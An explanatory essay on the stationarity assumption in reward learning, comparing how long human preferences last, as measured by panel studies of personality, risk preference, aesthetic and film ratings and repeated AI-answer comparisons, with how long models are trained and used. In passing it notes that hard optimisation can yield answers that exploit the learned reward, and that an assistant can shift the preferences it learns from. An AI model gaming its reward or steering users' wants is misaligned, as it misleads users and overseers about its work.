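# How long human preferences last compared with how long AI models are trained and used

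## The assumption that preferences stay the same

In reward learning, developers train an AI system on a goal inferred from human judgements instead of one written by hand. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use reward learning where good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good short poem, for example, but most people can compare two and say which they prefer.

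A trained model acts on choices that people made earlier. Standard methods assume that the preferences behind those choices have stayed the same. Preferences do change, so how well this assumption holds depends on how fast they change compared with how long developers take to train a model and how long people use it.

### From a comparison to a released model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the approach could work with modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video-game player and marked the clip they preferred. A program used these choices to fit a reward function, a rule that scores every moment of behaviour, while a learning algorithm trained the robot or player to get the highest predicted score it could. About an hour of human feedback was enough to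 teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, a large language model built by OpenAI. They started with a model that could already predict text, trained it on some answers that people had written, and then began the reward learning.

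First, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. Records of people choosing between, ranking or rating outputs are called preference data. Next, the developers fitted a reward model, a neural network that predicts, as a single number, how people would score an answer to a given prompt. They then used it to train the language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Hard enough optimisation produces answers that score well without being good, so a "KL penalty" discourages the language model from moving far from the starting model. Finally, the company releases the result, and people who had no part in the comparisons use it.

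By then the comparisons are in the past. Developers can repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on each newer model and training on them, but most of the comparisons Ouyang and colleagues used came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how RLHF has since become one part of a longer process called post-training. Other parts use examples to teach the model the format of a good reply, or reward it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Correct solutions stay correct, but the passage of time could matter in the preference stage, which deals with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify.

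### A reward without a date

Turning choices into scores takes a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, A and B for two answers to it, and r for the reward. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\, -\, r(x,B))}}$$

This is a logistic function of the difference in reward, so adding ten to every reward does not change the probability. If the two answers have equal rewards, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher, 88% if it is two points higher and 95% if it is three points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means choosing r to make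 the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula includes the prompt and each answer, but not the time. An answer gets the same reward whether the contractor judged it last week or five years ago, and whether the finished model writes it on release day or two years later. The formula therefore assumes stationarity, meaning that the preferences behind the data do not change between when they are recorded and when the system acts on them. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "key assumption" of current methods and uses a reward that depends on time, r(x, a, t). The section "Which time window matters" discusses rewards of this kind.

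Suppose a reward model is trained on comparisons without dates, and contractors prefer A to B 90% of the time in the first year of data collection and 10% in the second, with equally many comparisons in each year. The best single fit gives A and B equal scores, so the model predicts indifference, which is wrong for both years. Son and colleagues point out that such a change looks like noise in the labels. If the change comes after collection has ended, the data contain no trace of it.

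Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. The reward is then implicit in how much more likely the model has become to give each answer. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, which has no variable for when a comparison was made.

When Christiano and colleagues call their reward "non-stationary", they mean that their estimate of it changed as new comparisons came in. Their set-up did not allow for a change in the preferences of the person making the comparisons.

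Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, traces the assumption to the origins of reinforcement learning in control engineering, where a given action in a given state always earns the same reward. That is reasonable if the reward is the energy a machine saves. In RLHF, the reward comes from human judgement, which makes the environment "partly social", in the words of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and people's preferences can change between one judgement and the next.

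### Tastes, attitudes and values

When a contractor picks the better of two answers, her choice may reflect a taste, an attitude or a value. A taste is a liking for particular items or kinds of item. She may pick a three-line answer over a three-paragraph one because she likes short answers. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of an issue, group or practice. She may mark down an answer that argues for nuclear power because she is against it. A value is a broad goal that a person ranks against others across situations. If she ranks security above independence, she may prefer the more cautious of two pieces of advice on leaving a salaried job to start a business, and she would probably lean the same way on a question about mortgages.

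All of these reach the reward model in the same form, as one answer preferred to another, and are combined into a single score. A liking for short answers and a ranking of security above independence need not last equally long, so anyone who asks how long "preferences" last has to say which kind they mean. The word "value" is ambiguous too. In reinforcement learning, Lambert notes, it means a numerical estimate of future reward, and papers on RLHF do not always distinguish this from the ethical sense.

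### When the choice changes and the goal does not

People also choose differently for reasons that have little to do with what they ultimately want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of someone who has just eaten breakfast and does not want an AI assistant to serve another one. They are inclined not to count this as a change in the person's reward function, and they take the same view of a choice that changes only because a belief has changed. Someone who reads that a painkiller harms the liver and switches to another brand still wants relief without harm. Their preference between the brands came from that goal and a belief about the brands, and it changed because the belief did.

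*DRACULA* (2026), a study of AI agents that write research reports, describes a real user whose preference changed with the purpose of the report. The user first wanted the report to open with concise definitions of fall detection, which suited the audience they planned to share it with. Later they rejected that step because they meant to read the report themselves and already knew what a fall is.

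In the Bradley-Terry formula, circumstances like these belong in x. If the prompt states who will read the report, a single unchanging reward can predict both choices. Otherwise, the data contain the same prompt with opposite answers, just as they would if the user's preferences had reversed. Current reward learning mostly cannot distinguish a change in circumstances from a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore prefer to say that it captures a person's whole "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. They think that separating these would be very hard and would involve judgements about what ought to count.

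Some answers also change for no good reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people they analysed took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the pairs kept reappearing in shuffled form. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved many trade-offs. Some may have reconsidered what makes an allocation fair, while others may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices alone do not show which kind of change has occurred.

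Strictly speaking, the stationarity assumption is that the goal stays the same. A released model can also give outdated answers because the facts have changed, and up-to-date information may then correct them without any new preference comparisons.

### The defence in five premises

Critics of this assumption point out that people change. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object that the usual approach treats preferences as static, as well as complete, independent of context and unaffected by other people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system aligned to someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

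Someone who accepts that people change can still defend the assumption by arguing that preferences change slowly and AI models are replaced quickly, so a snapshot of preferences is good enough for as long as anyone uses it. This argument has five premises.

1. The preferences being learned last for years.
2. Training takes weeks or months, and developers replace a model within a year or two.
3. The stretch of time that matters is the training run or the model's service life, which is the time from its release to its retirement.
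4. The people whom the system serves have the same preferences as the people whose judgements it learned from.
5. The system does not itself move those preferences.

Conclusion: the stationarity assumption is a harmless approximation.

How long preferences last and how long models last can both be measured, and the argument is intuitively appealing because it compares the two figures. That comparison depends on Premise 3, which is a claim about when to start and stop measuring. No survey of human preferences could establish this premise. Someone who accepted both figures could still reject the conclusion by measuring a different interval.

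Premise 4 concerns who the people are. An argument about time needs it because the stability of one person's preferences doesn't help another person who never shared them. Ouyang and colleagues stated that the preferences they used came from contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who worked under instructions the researchers wrote. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) observe in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that training a single reward model on everyone's data implicitly assumes that preferences are both stable enough and alike enough. Premise 4 matters for a pooled target, a goal learned from many people's judgements together and applied to everyone. A personal target, learned from one user's own history and applied to that user, satisfies it automatically as long as the account has only one user.

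The figure in premise 1 relies on premise 5. Suppose a study finds that some preference lasts ten years among people in ordinary life. That is little evidence of how long the preference lasts among people whose daily assistant is shifting it. Carroll and colleagues model this possibility formally, and "When the AI changes what people want" examines it.

An approximation can be false but still harmless if the error it adds is small compared with both the other errors in the system and what is at stake.

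Learning from preferences also involves other sizeable errors. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the contractors who provided the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people usually rate an answer before acting on it, so the data reflect immediate approval more than how the advice turned out. A learned reward can also be exploited, as well as become outdated. *Controllable AI* (2026) treats these as separate failures and notes that the penalty for moving away from the starting model fixes neither.

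With that much noise, a drift that reversed two comparisons in a hundred over a model's service life would be hard even to detect. But a small drift can do more damage than an equal amount of noise, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while a shift in what people want changes many of them in the same direction.

The consequences of these errors vary even more than the errors themselves. Keswani and colleagues compare two systems that have fallen behind their users' preferences. A recommender system with an outdated model of its users' taste in films or music gives them worse entertainment, while a system for allocating medical resources keeps applying a policy that its users have since replaced with a fairer one. The same amount of drift could be harmless in the recommender system but affect who gets a kidney in the medical one.

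## What a measure of stability tells us

The defence's first premise is that the preferences being learned last for years. Most of the evidence on this comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions two or more times. They usually report a test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between people's answers to a question at two times. It is 1 if the first answers predict the second perfectly and 0 if they don't help predict them.

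A correlation of 0.5 may mean that preferences have changed a lot, but a question that measures a stable preference badly can produce the same figure.

### Change or a poor measure?

Suppose a survey asks people how willing they are to take risks, and their answers a year apart correlate at 0.54. Perhaps the question measures willingness perfectly and people have changed. If they keep changing at the same rate, the correlation after two years will be 0.54 × 0.54, or 0.29. Or perhaps nobody has changed and the question is noisy, because people waver between a 6 and a 7 or read the wording differently on different days. The correlation after two years will then still be 0.54, since this kind of noise doesn't build up over time. The one-year correlation is the same in both cases, but a reward model would go out of date quickly in the first and not at all in the second.

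Psychologists describe this noise with a measure's reliability, which is the share of the differences in scores that is not random error. If nobody has changed, the question in this example has a reliability of 0.54.

Researchers have disagreed over real cases of this kind. Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, compared teachers' ratings of about 170 schoolchildren with the same people's ratings of themselves 63 years later. The correlations ran from −0.05 to 0.12, which suggested that almost nothing of the teenagers' personalities remained. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, questioned the measurements. Different people had given the ratings at the two times, and a single question covered each characteristic, which Harris and colleagues had listed as a limitation. Damian and colleagues instead used self-reports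 from 1,795 Americans, collected in high school and again 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. The shorter interval may explain some of the difference, but the change of rater in the 2016 study probably explains a good deal of it.

A correlation can also be low because people hardly differ. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, use a version of reliability that makes this visible:

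$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance between sessions} + \text{error variance}}$$

Variance measures how widely scores spread. The variance between sessions comes from shifts that affect the whole group, such as improvement with practice. If everyone scores nearly the same, the top of the fraction is small, so reliability is low even when the instrument is precise.

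Hedge and colleagues had students do well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one task, students reported which way an arrow pointed while the arrows around it pointed the same way or the opposite way. In the first group of students, reaction times with matching arrows had a typical error of 24 milliseconds and a reliability of 0.74. The extra time students needed when the arrows conflicted had a smaller typical error, 15 milliseconds, but a reliability of only 0.40, because students differed much less in this delay. Across all the tasks, the reliability of the main measures ranged from 0 to 0.82. The same students also filled in a questionnaire about impulsiveness, which had a reliability between 0.70 and 0.91.

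### Three meanings of "stable"

Even with a perfect measure, preferences can be stable in one sense and unstable in another. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their positions relative to one another over time. Mean-level change is a shift in a group's average. Within-person stability is how consistently one person ranks several options or values in the same order. The invented scores below show how much these can differ. Six people rate brief and detailed answers out of ten in two different years.

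| Group | Person | Brief, year 1 | Detailed, year 1 | Brief, year 2 | Detailed, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| A | Ben | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A | Carla | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | Dan | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| B | Eva | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| B | Finn | 7 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

In group A, rank-order stability is perfect. Ana likes brief answers most and Carla likes them least in both years, so the test-retest correlation is 1. But the average rating of brief answers has fallen from 8 to 4, and all three people have switched from preferring brief answers to detailed ones.

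In group B, the averages have not changed, and everyone prefers brief answers in both years. But the test-retest correlation is −1, because Dan and Finn have swapped places.

### A correlation that levels off

Researchers need at least three rounds of measurement to separate noise from change. The sociologist David Heise published a method in 1969, which Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) explains with an example. Change accumulates, so the true stability from the first round to the third is the product of the stabilities over the two shorter intervals. Noise does not accumulate. It multiplies each observed correlation by the reliability R once, however long the interval. The product of the two short-interval correlations therefore contains R twice and the long-interval correlation contains it once, which gives

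$$R = \frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

If the three correlations are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.256, reliability is 0.8. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack applies the method on his blog, Replication Index, to an American study of midlife with three rounds about ten years apart. For neuroticism, the tendency towards negative emotions, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.80 over the ten-year intervals and 0.72 over the whole twenty years. These give a reliability of 0.87 and a true twenty-year stability of 0.83.

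Heise's method assumes that everything about a trait can change, so the correlation would reach zero if people lived long enough. Some data do not fit this assumption. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) discusses a study that followed people from the start of college to age 40. With measurement error removed, the average correlation was 0.68 from the start of college to the end and 0.62 from then to age 40. Under Heise's assumption, the correlation over the whole period would be the product of these, 0.42, but it was 0.55. Some of the differences between these people seem not to have been changing at all.

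Schimmack and a colleague had already built a model with room for such a permanent part. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, call it the Meta-Analytic Stability and Change model. It gives the test-retest correlation after t years as

$$r(t) = R\,[(1 - c) + c\,s^{t}]$$

R is the reliability, c is the share of the reliable variance that can change, and s is the year-to-year stability of that share. The remaining share, 1 − c, is permanent.

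Take R = 0.6, c = 0.5 and s = 0.8:

- at once: 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.60
- after one year: 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54
- after two years: 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64) = 0.49
- after ten years: 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.107) = 0.33

The one-year correlation is the 0.54 from the survey example, and here both noise and change lower it. Noise accounts for 0.40 of the 0.46 gap from a perfect correlation, and change for only 0.06.

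A single half-life can't summarize such a curve. The changing part of the correlation has a half-life of about 3.1 years, but the correlation as a whole has none, because it approaches 0.30, half its starting value, without ever reaching it. A half-life fitted to the whole correlation therefore depends on the length of the study. Fitting it to the first year's fall gives 6.6 years and predicts a correlation of 0.21 after ten years, when the actual figure is 0.33. Fitting it to the ten-year figure gives nearly 12 years and predicts a first-year fall from 0.60 to only 0.57, about half the actual fall. For AI models the second error matters more, because a half-life from a long panel study would understate how much people change in the year or two after their preferences were recorded.

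The model also needs more data than most studies have. It has three unknowns, so fitting it requires correlations over at least three different intervals. Three evenly spaced rounds provide only two intervals, one twice as long as the other. Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) notes that three rounds cannot separate the permanent part of personality from the changing part, and that few personality studies have four. Anusic and Schimmack avoided this problem by pooling many studies.

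### Personality as a benchmark

Psychologists have tracked personality traits since the 1930s, so although traits are not preferences, they are a useful comparison. Most of this research concerns the "Big Five": openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Roberts and DelVecchio's *The rank-order consistency of personality traits* (2000), an influential meta-analysis, combined 152 longitudinal studies. According to Schimmack's Replication Index, its average correlations were 0.55 after one year, 0.52 after five, 0.49 after ten and 0.25 after forty. The correlation drops by only 0.06 between the first year and the tenth, so most of the shortfall in the first year must be measurement error. If it were steady change, the correlation would be close to zero after ten years. After correcting for this error, Schimmack estimates stability in adulthood at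 about 0.98 over one year and 0.82 over ten. In his Twitter poll on one-year stability, only 11% of respondents chose the right answer, above 0.9.

Anusic and Schimmack estimated that 83% of the reliable variance in personality is permanent and 17% is open to change. For life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood, the changeable share was between 42% and 56%. Schimmack later doubted the estimate for personality. The model predicted that correlations in the oldest age group would be the same after twenty years as after ten, but in the midlife study they kept falling, as the figures for neuroticism show. The idea that correlations level off eventually is better supported. Fraley and Roberts (2005) had predicted from shorter studies that correlations starting in adolescence would settle at around 0.20, and Damian and colleagues' uncorrected figure after 50 years was 0.23.

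Stability also varies with age. Over a fixed interval of 6.7 years, Roberts and DelVecchio found correlations of 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A newer meta-analysis of 178,503 people, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), found little further rise after age 25. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) found that stability falls again in old age, and that changes in health account for the fall. They warn that studies can miss this fall if they drop people with missing later answers. All three studies found that stability is lowest in the young.

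The 2022 meta-analysis also found that narrow traits were less stable than broad ones. Personality figures may therefore overstate the stability of something as specific as a preference for brief answers.

### Risk preference

Risk preference, a person's willingness to take risks, is closer to what reward learning deals with, and the evidence on it is unusually good. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) gathered 33 panels with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. They computed 74,264 test-retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years and fitted the Anusic-Schimmack model to them.

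There were three kinds of measure. Propensity measures record how willing people say they are to take risks. Frequency measures record how often people say they do risky things. Behavioural measures are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst.

| Kind of measure | Average reliability (95% interval) | Least reliable domain | Most reliable domain |
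|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported propensity | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | Work, 0.52 | Recreation, 0.66 |
| Reported frequency | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | Ethics, 0.18 | Smoking, 0.91 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) | Insurance, 0.21 | Investment, 0.33 |

The tasks are far less reliable than the questions, but Bagaïni and colleagues found that the other two parameters, the share open to change and its yearly stability, were similar across the three kinds of measure. The tasks do worse mainly because they are noisier, and their low reliability does not mean that the appetite for risk people show in them changes faster.

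The domain (the area of life in which people take the risk) made the most difference to the frequency measures. The figure of 0.91 for smoking may reflect steady behaviour without a steady preference because, as Bagaïni and colleagues point out, frequency measures also pick up addiction and opportunity. A person who smokes 15 cigarettes a day in both surveys may have wanted to stop the whole time.

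As in personality research, stability was highest in middle age for propensity measures, and reports of drinking, drug use and smoking followed a similar pattern. Answers about driving and ethical behaviour were less stable overall, with larger changes in young adulthood and midlife. Stability on the tasks had no clear relationship with age. Men and women hardly differed in stability on any kind of measure.

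Bagaïni and colleagues also examined why some test-retest correlations are higher than others. The factors they recorded explained about half of the variation. The panel the data came from explained 18.8%, the domain 13.5%, the length of the interval 6.8%, age 5.4% and the kind of measure 4.2%. The time between two surveys therefore mattered less than who ran them and what they asked about, so a figure from a single panel may be a poor guide to how long preferences last.

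When the researchers applied the same model to earlier data on personality, self-reported risk preference was somewhat less stable than the Big Five and self-esteem. The tasks were less reliable than every other measure in the comparison, including questions about mood.

The measures also differ in which people they rank as risk-takers. The average correlation between pairs of measures was 0.17. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a study of similar measures, cites 0.5 as the minimum for two measures meant to capture the same thing. Propensity measures came closest to that minimum, with an average correlation of 0.41 with one another. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 between tasks and propensity measures, 0.06 between frequency and propensity measures, and 0.02 between tasks and frequency measures.

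Noise lowers these figures, but not enough to explain how low they are. Two measures of exactly the same thing can correlate at most at the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For an average task and an average propensity question, this limit is √(0.25 × 0.61), or 0.39, more than twice the correlation Bagaïni and colleagues observed. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. The tasks and the questions probably measure different things.

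### Learning from choices instead of self-descriptions

This matters for reward learning because preference data consist mostly of choices. A contractor picks the better of two answers rather than describing her tastes in general. She works in a fixed format and with instructions, much like someone choosing between two lotteries in a laboratory.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, compared people's choices in risk-taking tasks with their descriptions of themselves. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking, and 109 of them repeated the measures six months later. The average test-retest correlation was 0.68 for propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for tasks. A general factor, which summarises what the measures have in common, had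 a test-retest correlation of 0.85, but it explained little or nothing of how people behaved in the tasks. Tasks correlated with self-descriptions at an average of 0.06 and with one another at 0.08, so people who took more risks than others in one task were hardly more likely to do so in another.

They suggest several reasons. People may work out what they prefer on the spot, guided by the task's wording and layout, so a different layout produces a different preference. Some tasks also require skill with numbers, and the sums at stake may have been too small for people to care about. Questionnaires, by contrast, let people draw on memories of many real situations, which averages out the peculiarities of each one.

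No one has shown that choices between AI answers behave like choices between lotteries. If they do, the first premise of the defence is not fully supported. The best evidence that preferences last comes from people describing themselves, and it may not apply to the choices the system learns from. Those choices could depend heavily on how the comparison was set up. A reward model trained on them would then be partly wrong from the start, and collecting new comparisons every month in the same format would not fix it.

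*A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, a study of more than 250 people, found that tasks become more reliable as people complete more trials, though it may take several sessions to get a measure as stable as a trait. Averaging over trials removes noise that varies from one choice to the next, but not the effect of a task format that stays the same. Frey and colleagues found that even combining several lottery tasks into one score did little to raise the score's test-retest correlation.

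Low reliability is also less of a problem for systems trained on a pooled target than for those trained on a personal one. If every contractor prefers a correct answer to a garbled one, there are no differences between people for a test-retest correlation to measure, so reliability is zero. Yet a reward model can learn this preference easily, and the preference will probably last. Such agreement is useful for a pooled target, but a personal target has to capture how users differ, so the low reliability of choices is a real obstacle.

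### One person's ordering of options

A test-retest correlation, even from a perfectly reliable measure, shows whether people keep their positions relative to each other. Reward learning depends on which of two options a person prefers, which can't be inferred from that person's position relative to others. In the invented scores, a reward model trained on first-year data would get every second-year comparison wrong in group A, despite a correlation of 1, and every one right in group B, despite a correlation of −1.

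The closest equivalent in personality research is the profile, the pattern of high and low scores across one person's traits. In *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022) followed an initial 259 American college students for a year and a half. The group averages showed no steady rise or fall on any trait, and students largely kept their positions relative to one another. Yet 35% of the students' profiles changed shape by more than measurement error would explain, and about half did when the researchers split the five traits into ten narrower ones. Earlier studies had put the share at 10% and 17%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

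In Damian and colleagues' 50-year study, the average correlation between a person's two profiles was 0.37. Much of this came from the pattern that most people share. The correlation was 0.17 for the part of the profile that set a person apart from the average.

*Are Some People More Consistent?* (Wright and Jackson, 2022) found in data on 21,616 people that some keep much the same profile from survey to survey while others keep changing, and that this difference between people tends to persist. An average correlation hides that difference. A reward learned from last year's choices could still suit one member of a panel and be badly out of date for another.

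However, a person who has become more extraverted than conscientious has not reversed a choice between two answers. The repeated kidney decisions in Keswani and colleagues' study are closer to what reward learning needs, because each person's choices can be compared with their own earlier ones, but they cover only two weeks. The section "Which time window matters" sets out the further assumptions needed to estimate reversed choices from the longer panels.

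## How long tastes last

When a contractor prefers one answer to another, she is judging two particular items. The closest evidence on how long such judgements last comes from studies in which people judged the same pictures, films or AI answers more than once. People often contradicted themselves, even though the gap between judgements was only days or weeks in most of these studies. It is less clear whether they would contradict themselves much more often after a year.

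### Ranking the same pictures twice

*How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) analysed rankings by 76 people aged 3 to 99. Each person ranked four sets of eight pictures from least to most favourite: landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits and photographs of the same sitters. Everyone repeated the rankings 14 days later, without having been told in advance that they would.

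The researchers counted how many places each picture had moved. Identical rankings would give 0, and two random rankings give 2.63 on average.

| Age group | People | Average places moved per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 |
| 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 |
| 20–22 | 16 | 1.07 |
| 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 |
| Older adults (average age 74) | 15 | 1.69 |

Tastes were least stable in the youngest children, and they were less stable in older adults than in younger adults. The groups were small, and the older adults lived in Austria while everyone else lived in the United States, so the pattern by age is only approximate.

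For a reward model, the relevant measure is how many pairs changed order, and the table puts a lower limit on that number. Swapping two neighbouring pictures reverses one pair and moves two pictures by one place each, so the number of reversed pairs is at least half the total number of places moved. Across all ages, pictures moved 1.44 places on average, or 11.5 places for a set of eight. So an average of at least 5.8 of the 28 possible pairs were reversed, or 21%. For the students aged 20 to 22, the most stable group, the minimum is 15%.

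Pugach and colleagues also report an average rank correlation of only 0.27 between the two sessions, and conclude that the reliability of preference judgements falls off rapidly over days. The correlation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results, because pictures that move 1.44 places on average would normally give a correlation of about 0.6. The study also compared only two sessions, two weeks apart, which cannot show how fast reliability falls.

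Earlier studies suggest that the correlation between people's preferences at two different times falls slowly as the gap grows. Students' ratings of how attractive faces were had a test-retest correlation of 0.74 after a week. Nine adults' preferences among geometric shapes had correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7 after about five months. If the first week's shortfall from a perfect correlation had come from tastes changing at a steady rate, the correlation after five months would have been close to zero.

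The matched pictures revealed another weakness, unrelated to time. Within a single session, people's rankings of the painted portraits and of the photographs of the same sitters differed by about 2.4 places per picture, not far from chance. Liking a portrait did little to predict liking a photograph of the same person. A reward model constantly has to make this kind of prediction, using the answers people judged to estimate how they would judge answers nobody has seen.

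### Film ratings and the magic barrier

People are inconsistent about films too. In a 2009 experiment, people rated the same films more than once on a five-star scale, and their ratings differed by a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of between 0.557 and 0.816. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference. An RMSE of 0.557 would result if 31% of the ratings changed by exactly one star and the rest stayed the same, and an RMSE of 0.816 would result if 67% did.

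*Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which users rated the same film trailers repeatedly. Only 35% kept their ratings constant, while about half used two different ratings and 15% used three or more.

This inconsistency limits how accurate a recommender system can appear to be. Suppose each rating r is the sum of the person's average rating of that film, μ, and a random error ε:

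$$r = \mu + \varepsilon$$

The best possible system would predict μ every time. It would still miss the actual ratings by ε, so its RMSE would be

$$B = \sqrt{\text{average variance of } \varepsilon}$$

Researchers call B the "magic barrier". A system that scores below it on old ratings has probably fitted noise.

When people rate a film twice, both ratings contain an error. If the errors are independent and nobody's taste has changed, the difference between the ratings has twice the variance of one error, so the barrier is the RMSE between the two ratings divided by √2. The film experiment's figures give a barrier of 0.39 to 0.58 stars. A recommender at the barrier would predict its users' average tastes exactly and still have a measured error of around half a star.

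*Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* describes an attempt to measure the barrier on Moviepilot, a commercial film site. In spring 2011, 306 users gave 6,299 new opinions on films they had already rated. The method treats every difference between the old rating and the new one as noise, so the estimated barrier would also rise if a user had come to dislike a film since first rating it.

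Noise on this scale can affect which system looks best. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize*, applied their own measurements of people's inconsistency to a contest in which teams predicted film ratings. They estimated that the third- and fourth-place teams would swap positions in about one of four repeated evaluations, and that the order of the teams from ninth to twelfth was close to random.

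### Judging the same AI answers again

There is little direct evidence on how long people's preferences between AI answers last, and it is recent. The best test is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like assistants to use memories about the user. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons of the same answers, without seeing their earlier choices.

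Participants preferred the same answer again in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Tossing a coin would give 50%. Participants who didn't repeat their choice may not always have reversed it, because they could also say that the answers were about the same.

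With only 75 comparisons, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and ten people are too few to represent users in general. Still, 68% is low, given that the contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another about 73% of the time, though on different material.

A person's choices can differ from one occasion to the next even if her taste hasn't changed. Suppose she always prefers answer A but picks it only 80% of the time, because she is distracted or the difference is small. If she chooses twice, she picks A both times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and B both times with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Her two choices therefore agree 68% of the time, whether they are three days or three years apart.

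The same calculation gives a magic barrier, or upper limit on accuracy, for comparisons. If people pick their favourite 80% of the time, even a perfect reward model can predict only 80% of their choices. For the "much better" comparisons, the limit is about 85%. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was tested only on comparisons of this clearer kind and reached 72.8%, so human inconsistency explains some of its errors but not all.

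People are also inconsistent when they score a single answer. The PRISM dataset contains people's scores for AI answers on a 100-point scale. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched it for cases in which one person had scored nearly identical exchanges. They found 683 such pairs, and in 20% of them the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

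Ghafouri and colleagues think these two cases differ. People have almost nothing to like or dislike in a greeting, so their scores may be close to arbitrary. The answer about West could strike the same reader as balanced one day and evasive another. But they sorted the cases by reading them, and nobody asked the annotators why their scores had changed.

Some inconsistency comes from practice. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) followed people learning to recognise techniques of social influence in text. Their labels before and after the work agreed only moderately, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts among them were more consistent, at 0.51. Perfect agreement would have meant that nobody had learned anything. Contractors who compare thousands of AI answers may also become better judges, which would make their later choices differ from their earlier ones.

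Annotators can also become stricter or more lenient overall. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences from research papers, including whether each was annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one kept the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second annotator labelled the first and second batches on different days. For one group of papers, the share of sentences this annotator labelled annoying rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, but stayed flat within each batch.

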